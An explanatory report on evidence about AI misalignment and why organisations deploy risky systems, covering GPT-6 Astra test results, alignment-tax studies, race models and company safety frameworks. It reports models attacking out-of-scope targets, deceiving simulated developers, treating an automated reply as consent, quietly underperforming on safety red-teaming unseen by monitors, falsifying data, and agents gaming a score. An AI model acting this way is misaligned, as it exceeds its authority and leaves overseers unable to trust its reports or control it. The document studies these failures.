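UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested, after the July incident, whether Astra would also attack targets outside its task. Before the public release, the testers gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which other AI models simulated every tool and outside system, so no action could reach a real target. They also switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

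*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra carried out full attacks on simulated software projects outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. The attacks included deceiving the projects' simulated developers. Sol completed an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. When UK AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

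OpenAI's system card, first published 25 days before the institute's report, gives different figures from the institute's testing. It lists attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 per cent is well below the report's 29.2 per cent, so the two sets of results must differ in the runs they include or in what they count as an attack, and they should not be pooled. In both, clearer instructions removed most of the attacks but not all.

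Ignorance of the rules does not explain the attacks well. OpenAI reports that, in a subset of runs likely to lead to attacks, Astra's chain of thought always considered the scope of the task. Astra also often asked for permission. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as consent even after noting that no human had written the message. Constantin lists other justifications Astra gave, including that the attack would do no harm and that no rule forbade it. This behaviour looks more like a weak commitment to limits than a hidden long-term goal.

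Astra had already gone through safety training that penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, and it did well on OpenAI's own tests. In one test, designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In the institute's simulations, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Safety training had therefore removed the behaviour in one kind of test but not in another. OpenAI had warned that a rate of zero on its test did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

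One proposed explanation for such gaps is the shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some safety training changes a model's visible responses more readily than the knowledge and reasoning behind them. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), studies of selected models are consistent with this hypothesis but do not establish it for safety training in general.

Misalignment can survive testing because the tests miss it or because the developer finds it and releases the model anyway. Only the first is a technical failure. OpenAI included the institute's early figures in the system card, so it knew about Astra's attacks. (It later scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests, as Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, recounts.)

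There is also some evidence of misalignment that tests missed. The institute's pre-release tests found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. Two months after the release, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. Underperformance is especially hard to interpret because a model that holds back can produce the same work as one that lacks the skill.

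### Capability and propensity

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked for its best effort, whereas a propensity test measures how often it does something unasked. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations without alerting the monitors, Astra could do so, which shows that it is capable of deceiving its overseers. To measure propensity, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

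An assessor needs results on both a model's capabilities and its propensity to misbehave. A model that cannot evade its monitors is fairly safe under monitoring, even if it often misbehaves. Once it can evade them, safety depends much more on its propensity to misbehave, which is harder to measure.

How often a model misbehaves depends on the situation, so no single number describes its propensity. A plainer sentence about scope cut Astra's attack rate from 52 to 8 per cent in the most provocative scenarios. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8 per cent of cases, but in 8.0 per cent when it had a written policy on when to ask for approval. Testers also deliberately choose difficult situations, so the rates they find are usually higher than those in everyday use.

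Low rates can still add up to many incidents. If Astra's rate of serious flags on the simulated coding tasks held, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such flags. OpenAI cautions that work inside the company differs from customers' work, so this figure is only an indication of scale.

### Evaluation awareness

Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. It concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

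Some arithmetic shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of test runs. It misbehaves at rate *a* in those runs and at rate *q* in the others, and *q* is also its rate in real use. The measured rate is then

*m* = (1 − *r*)*q* + *ra*.

If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, *a* is zero and the true rate is *m*/(1 − *r*). A measured rate of 0.2 per cent would then mean a true rate of 0.4 per cent if the model recognised half the runs as tests, and 4 per cent if it recognised 95 per cent of them. We cannot tell from the chain of thought which figure is closer to the truth, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

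More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either Astra's or Sol's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that the improvement came only from recognising tests, although the models may have recognised some tests without saying so in their reasoning.

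A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes bad results weaker evidence. The model may attack because it believes that nothing real is at stake, in which case *a* is high and *q* could be zero. Astra often considered whether its environment was a simulation and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were simulated, we could infer little from the 29.2 per cent figure about how it would treat real ones.

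Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt such a reassuring reading. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation to find out why the model had attacked. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, as it had in the original incident, when they were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Jackson quotes Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, as saying that Astra likewise attacked even targets it had stated were real.

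Evaluation awareness therefore weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. A model that behaves well in a test it recognised might behave in almost any way elsewhere. If it behaves badly, the test still shows what it will do when it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its targets are not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

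### How cheaply can developers remove known failures?

If ordinary training produces misalignment, the cost claim depends on what it takes to remove it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the task of removing it. The study covered ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, reward hacking, power-seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, it used a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

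Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined the three to five results as a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one. They also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

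For all ten failures, the best method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

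Another experiment was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

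This is good evidence that developers can cheaply reduce failures they already know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about other failures. The agents need a score to optimize, and the institute first had to build a scenario that brought out Astra's attacks. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where reward hacking would be expected to return. Monitoring found that the agents themselves cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score.

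Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a broader reason for caution. Alignment research includes vague tasks whose results people cannot easily judge. On such tasks, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned a model when they had not. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures with clear measurements, so their success does not show that automated research would be reliable on vaguer tasks.

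### Measuring the alignment tax

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax as lost ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a model that falls from 80 to 77 has a tax of three points. This definition compares a model only with its earlier version, whereas the cost claim concerns how much money and time a developer would need to recover the three points while keeping the model aligned.

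Some measurements show that making a model safer reduces its general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. The survey calls this loss a tax and defines it as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* instead recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable, because the studies measure different aspects of the trade-off.

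How much alignment training affects capabilities appears to depend heavily on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data to improve alignment, and found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Chen and colleagues' results also varied by method. For three of the seven failures that the human researchers worked on, only the agents found methods that both improved the safety score and passed the capability check.

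A tax can also take the form of unnecessary refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) put questions about 16 countries to a range of models. Those trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of harmless ones, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. The tax did not vary significantly with model size, but in two model families it rose with each further stage of training. A developer may want a model to decline some sensitive questions, so not all of the difference comes from unnecessary refusals.

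Comparisons between finished models give little sign that alignment greatly reduces capability. If it regularly did, we might expect a company's more capable models to do worse on safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that, within organisations, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Models from different organisations with similar capability scores also differed in safety. This suggests that safety is not simply a by-product of capability, but it doesn't show what developers gave up to make some models safer. Newer models may also improve in both capability and safety because their developers spend more on each.

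Astra is more capable than Sol, did better on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment whenever it uses tools for customers, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. A benchmark score would not reflect the expense of this monitoring, although a competitor could save money by leaving it out.

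### What is established

Researchers have established that misaligned AI systems can be built deliberately. They have also established that ordinary training can produce systems that make false reports, cheat and occasionally go seriously beyond the scope of their task, but not that it can produce a lasting aim hostile to people. How much each part of training contributes is still uncertain.

Astra still had some unintended behaviour after safety training when OpenAI released it, so in this limited sense such behaviour is known to survive training. How often it occurs in real use and how much of it testers miss are matters of judgement, because models increasingly recognise tests and their written reasoning has become less reliable evidence.

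The cost claim is not established. The evidence suggests that the cost is modest for known, measurable failures and depends on the method. None of these measurements compares the costs of two leading systems that are equally capable but differ in alignment, and none covers systems whose work people can no longer check. For such systems, one forecaster could give the cost claim a probability of 20 per cent and another 70 per cent without either contradicting the experimental evidence.

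All these experiments used systems that developers, nearly always companies, had chosen to build. The results therefore cover only the kinds of AI that someone wanted to fund, and other designs could be easier or harder to align.

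## How an organisation comes to deploy a misaligned system

Unsafe products often stay in the laboratory because nobody can sell them. An AI system that tried to take power from people would also endanger its owner, who could face lawsuits and public anger even if the attempt failed. Carlsmith therefore asks why anyone would deploy such a system and answers with a simple model of the decision.

### Beliefs, benefits and costs

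In the model, a company, laboratory or government has built a highly capable system, and its managers can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Carlsmith supposes that the system is misaligned and will seek power once it is in use, but the managers may not know this. Their choice depends on how likely they think misalignment is, and on what they expect to gain or lose in either case.

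Managers may underestimate the chance of misalignment because they have tested too little or with poor tools. Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, or the system may have deceived the testers. Managers are also less likely to suspect an alignment failure if they have rarely seen one and their field seldom discusses them.

The possible benefits of deployment include profit, prestige, national power, the excitement of discovery and the chance to cure diseases. Managers may also want to keep up with a competitor, or to deploy before someone else does. A misaligned system can provide many of these benefits for a time. Managers who suspect a fault may still expect to profit before it causes trouble, or to contain the damage when it does.

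An organisation that deploys a misaligned system could lose sales, face legal penalties and damage its reputation, and it could harm the public and its managers' own families. Carlsmith thinks this personal danger makes AI different from climate change, where polluters usually suffer little from their own emissions, and only after a delay. But a single deployment may add very little to the chance of a catastrophe, and people have often risked their lives for power, glory or a cause.

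Carlsmith concludes that the main danger comes from systems that are useful and look well behaved. A system that ignores instructions or immediately tries to hack its reward is of little use, and even a reckless company will probably test a product enough to notice such behaviour. The systems that pass will mostly do what people want. This is good evidence that they are useful, but weaker evidence that they are aligned. A misaligned system may behave well during testing because deployment would give it more influence. Another may have no such plan and behave badly only in situations the tests did not cover.

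Carlsmith compares these systems to chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be smarter than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they do not care about being helpful. If a pandemic broke out, governments would find it hard not to use them, and a politician who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it. As people relied on the chimpanzees for more tasks, the chimpanzees would get more opportunities to take power.

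### When deployment pays

A formula makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that deployment brings the organisation a benefit *B* if the system is aligned and a cost *C* if it is misaligned, and that the managers believe the probability of misalignment is *q*. The expected gain from deployment is

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qC*.

If holding the system back brings neither gain nor loss, deploying it has a positive expected value when *q* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*). With *B* = 1 and *C* = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent.

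A misaligned system may harm society much more than it harms the company. If the harm to society were worth 999, the threshold for society would be only 0.1 per cent. A company that put the chance of misalignment at 5 per cent would expect to gain 0.5 by deploying, while society could expect to lose 49.

The law can narrow this gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but only up to a point. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company may give too little weight to catastrophic failures because it cannot pay more than it has. If the company in the example is worth 9, it loses 9 whether the damage is 9 or 999. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If the managers count only half the loss because it would come years later,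 *C* falls to 4.5 and the company's threshold rises to 18 per cent.

Competition raises the threshold in another way, by penalising delay. Suppose the company would lose 1 to a rival if it held its system back. Deployment is now worthwhile if its expected value is above −1, so the condition becomes (1 − *q*) − 9*q* > −1, and the threshold rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The company will accept twice the risk, although the system is no safer. Society's threshold stays at 0.1 per cent if the rival gains whatever the company loses.

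The effect can be far stronger if a disaster would hit everyone and the rival will deploy regardless of what the company does. Suppose the two systems are built with such similar methods that either both are aligned or both are misaligned. The company is then equally likely to suffer the disaster whether it waits or deploys. The loss from the disaster, *C*, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the company does better by deploying, however large *C* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence and reaches a similar result, with players deploying early regardless of the size of the catastrophe. My arithmetic above would change if waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, or if the rival's system were more likely to be safe.

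The number of organisations also matters. Suppose that five companies have built similar systems, each with a 15 per cent chance of misalignment, and that each company would deploy only if it put the risk below 10 per cent. None would deploy if it judged the risk correctly. But if each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly putting the risk below 10 per cent, and they err independently, the chance that at least one deploys is 67 per cent. Carlsmith likens this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

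### What a passed test is worth

Managers rely partly on tests to estimate *q*. Suppose that a company trains 1,000 candidate systems and 200 of them are misaligned. Its tests catch 80 per cent of the misaligned systems and wrongly fail 10 per cent of the aligned ones. Then 720 aligned systems and 40 misaligned ones pass, so about 5.3 per cent of the systems that pass are misaligned. This is below the company's threshold of 10 per cent, so the company deploys any system that passes.

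Over ten independent releases, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is 1 − 0.947¹⁰, or about 42 per cent. Real releases are unlikely to be fully independent, since a company often reuses its training methods. If all ten systems had the same faults, the chance would be only 5.3 per cent, but any misalignment would affect all ten.

A company that finds a fault will usually retrain the system and test it again. This may remove the fault or only change how the system behaves in the test. The table shows what happens if retraining against the test cuts the detection rate to 40 per cent while the share of misaligned candidates stays the same.

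| Misaligned systems that the tests catch | Candidates that pass | Misaligned share of those that pass | Chance of at least one in ten releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 5.3% | 42% |
| 40% | 84% | 14.3% | 79% |

The company could mistake the higher pass rate for progress on alignment. If it still believes that its tests catch 80 per cent of misaligned systems, it will keep deploying, even though the true risk is now above its threshold. A company that would lose 1 to a rival by waiting would deploy even if it knew the true risk was 14.3 per cent, because its threshold is 20 per cent.

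GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's own test but did attack outside targets in UK AISI's simulations. This could be because OpenAI's test had become less able to detect misalignment, although the tests also differed in other ways.

The threshold determines how good the tests need to be. In this example, they must catch more than 60 per cent of misaligned systems to bring the risk below 10 per cent, and more than 99.6 per cent to bring it below society's threshold of 0.1 per cent. When the threshold is 20 per cent, any test that does better than chance is enough, because 20 per cent of the candidates were misaligned to begin with.

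### Racing to be first

In the threshold formula, the rival's behaviour is fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that respond to one another. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

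A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where the teams do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2.

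| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the top row, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by half that amount, whatever the number of teams. The reduction also makes a disaster more likely, but this matters to the team only if it would have won anyway. With two teams, that happens half the time, which is enough to make complete safety the best choice. With five, it happens only a fifth of the time, so each team has less to lose by reducing safety and chooses a safety level of 0.4.

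A weak team is more inclined to take risks when it knows its own capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team bases its precautions on its lead over the second team, and takes almost none if the two are nearly level. Lowering enmity to *e* = 0.5 reduces the risk with five teams from 60 to 20 per cent when nobody knows any capabilities, and from 67 to 45 per cent when they are all public.

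Adding teams can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions in determining who wins, only weak teams skimp on precautions. A weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

The teams in this model choose their safety levels only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When this risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, in which the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up,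 is. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

When firms can respond to each other, a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Publishing capabilities could therefore reduce the danger in a longer contest where firms have time to respond, even though it could increase the danger in a single close one.

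In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot resume development once they stop. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. If the firms can see each other stop immediately, neither will go beyond a certain limit. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or has too little trust that the other is rational, both may keep racing until disaster is certain.

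In these models, companies take excessive risks because they bear only part of the harm they cause and because they want to beat their rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much each reason contributes in an illustrative race between three AI laboratories. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would extend the race to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 per cent.

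Gan attributes 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the contest for first place, averaging over the two possible orders of removing the contest and the shared hazard. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on research, and only a strong contest can explain such a fast race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent.

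The model also leaves out losses to the public. The threshold example includes them. In that example, ignoring harm to others raises the acceptable risk a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 per cent, while having a rival only doubles it. Limiting competition could therefore slow a race considerably but still leave companies taking more risk than the public would accept.

### Safer methods and riskier choices

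Better safety methods reduce the risk of using a given system, but they can encourage people to use a more dangerous one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled this effect, known as risk compensation, in a race between two states to deploy a risky technology. If the states are not yet using the most dangerous version, making that version safer may persuade them to start. This can cancel some of the benefit of the safety work or increase the overall risk.

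In the threshold example, suppose that a company can choose between a powerful system worth 1 and a weaker one worth 0.4, and would lose 9 if the one it deployed were misaligned. The weaker system has a 1 per cent chance of misalignment, so its expected value is 0.31. The powerful one has an 8 per cent chance and an expected value of 0.2, so the company deploys the weaker one.

Researchers then reduce the powerful system's chance of misalignment to 5 per cent. Its expected value rises to 0.5, so the company switches to it. The company benefits, but the public's risk from the deployed system rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Further research would have to bring the powerful system's risk below 1 per cent before the public was safer than at the start. If the company had been using the powerful system all along, every reduction in its risk would have made the public safer.

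Stafford and colleagues also found that the lagging state can be the more dangerous of the two. If the two states are very hostile and the laggard is capable enough to have a chance of winning, it may gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to wait.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when they fall behind. Participants raced against each other in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

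The threshold formula suggests that players should be more careful when the maximum risk is 90 per cent than when it is 60. But the planned comparison found no significant difference between the groups facing these two risks, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence that falling behind made them less careful, as the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Managers have more at stake than these players and more time to think, so they may respond more to the size of the risk.

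### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

Carlsmith warns that abstract models of competition may be a poor guide to real industries. Drug makers, for example, also benefit from being first to market, but they have not generally abandoned safety to get there. He cites Askell and colleagues, who think the most plausible explanation is that drug makers bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Regulation, industry standards, legal liability and customers together keep safety at a level that most people accept.

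Each of these can change the threshold for deployment. If courts could make the company in the earlier example pay 99 instead of 9, its threshold without a rival would fall from 10 to 1 per cent. Customers who refuse to buy untested products reduce the benefit of releasing one. A regulator that makes every company wait for approval removes the penalty a company faces for waiting while its rivals release. That would bring the threshold back from 20 to 10 per cent, even if liability stayed the same.

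Askell and colleagues argue that these protections are likely to be weaker for AI. Customers find it hard to judge whether a complex AI system is safe, and developers and regulators may not know how to measure its risks. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Companies can also move to countries with looser rules, and the technology may change faster than the law. Testing is also harder because a leading AI model, unlike a drug, can recognise that it is being tested.

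When Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, little regulation was aimed specifically at AI. California's Senate Bill 53 now gives large developers a legal reason to keep to the limits in their safety frameworks, but it is weaker than drug approval because each developer sets its own limits.

Being first may also be worth less than it is in the race models. Askell and colleagues point out that a later entrant to a market can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and will know more about what customers and regulators want. Some studies suggest that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If a company loses nothing by waiting, having a rival gives it no reason to accept more risk. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also treat companies as if they cared only about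 profit, although they do not believe this.

The comparison with drug makers is most reassuring about failures that customers can notice and companies can afford to pay for. If a coding agent deletes customers' files, its developer can expect complaints, lost sales and perhaps lawsuits, which give it a reason to fix the fault. A system that works well for years and then causes a catastrophe would give no such warning, and its developer could not pay for the damage. Askell and colleagues expect that if AI advances in sudden leaps, safeguards that apply before deployment, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, will work better than liability afterwards.

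## Commercial pressure and safety culture in AI companies

Race models predict that a company will accept more risk when a rival is close behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say something similar in their safety frameworks, where each explains how another developer's conduct could affect its own precautions. A company can rewrite or ignore its framework, so these documents are better evidence of the pressure managers expect than of what they will do.

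### When a rival moves first

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a section on marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (rewritten in February 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) deal with the same problem in different ways.

| Company | Operative words | Stated reason |
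|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | A rival's poorly protected system raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it |
| Anthropic | On its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
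| Google | If similar models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | Some protections do much less for society unless every developer adopts them |

OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its own requirements if another company develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce any change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's and share information to prove it. OpenAI summarized the policy in its public announcement as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

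These conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its standards all the way to a careless rival's level, but they allow it to go most of the way. Its minimum standard depends on the least careful developer with a comparable system. The condition about overall risk is a tighter limit, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it, with the company's leaders deciding after an internal panel makes a recommendation. OpenAI has promised to disclose when it uses the clause, so outsiders should at least be able to tell.

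The clause may not last in this form. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it because GPT-6 Astra had come close to the framework's highest threshold for cyber capability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

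Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI because it had promised more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment, whatever other companies did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now considers this commitment a mistake, arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If it paused while others continued, it says, the world could become less safe, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without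 help from regulators.

Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it changed its policy in anticipation. Its argument also assumes that a pause would not persuade any rival to slow down. The threshold calculation for two companies had a different result when one company's waiting could influence the other.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies to a close race against a careless rival, or against rivals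 whose care Anthropic cannot judge. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts the fewest precautions when the leaders know they are nearly level, so the policy does not require delay in some of the cases where the pressure is likely to be greatest.

Anthropic has partly addressed this. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that its commitments do not cover. Anthropic first revised the policy on this point in April, and called that month's changes mostly clarifications. The promise is hard to break because it only requires Anthropic to consider pausing. The policy also contains a firmer, procedural rule. If rivals' conduct plays a major part in Anthropic's case for going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight of the company, must explicitly approve the risk assessment.

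Google's framework distinguishes between misuse and misalignment. When Google decides whether its protections against misuse are good enough for release, it considers what similar models from other companies can do and how well protected they are. Google does not list rivals' protections among the considerations for the equivalent decision about misalignment. It lists the effectiveness of its own measures, the model's propensities and the severity of related events. (Rivals do matter in both cases to how strongly Google guards a model against theft.)

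The distinction is justified because a second release can add more risk from misalignment than from misuse. Suppose a rival has released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, with a 5 per cent chance that somebody succeeds. A second model with the same weakness adds little risk, because people who want such help can already get it. Now suppose each model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster through its own misalignment. If the chances are independent, the second release raises the total risk from 5 to 9.75 per cent, and five such models would bring it to 23 per cent. The total would stay near 5 per cent only if the models had the same faults.

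OpenAI's clause makes no such exception. For each dangerous capability, its framework covers safeguards against malicious users and safeguards against a misaligned model, and the clause lets OpenAI adjust both. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent most reductions in the safeguards against misalignment, if OpenAI applies it strictly.

### Shorter tests

Competition can also reduce the time a company spends looking for faults. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the process and linked the change to pressure to keep ahead of competitors. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied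 that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after these reports. The framework's assessments start with automated tests. If a model stays below certain warning levels, the internal panel may recommend no further action. The panel can also ask for a deeper study, which may include work by human experts.

Whether shorter tests are worse depends on how quickly testers find faults. Suppose a fault takes an average of two months to find, with the same chance of discovery each day. Testers would find it 95 per cent of the time in six months, but only about 10 per cent of the time in six days. If automation made them ten times faster, their chance in six days would rise to about two-thirds. OpenAI's reply could therefore be true even if the tests miss more than before. Automation also helps most with faults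 that someone already knows how to look for. In 2026, Apollo Research still cited limited testing time as one reason for concluding little from GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour.

### Pressures towards caution

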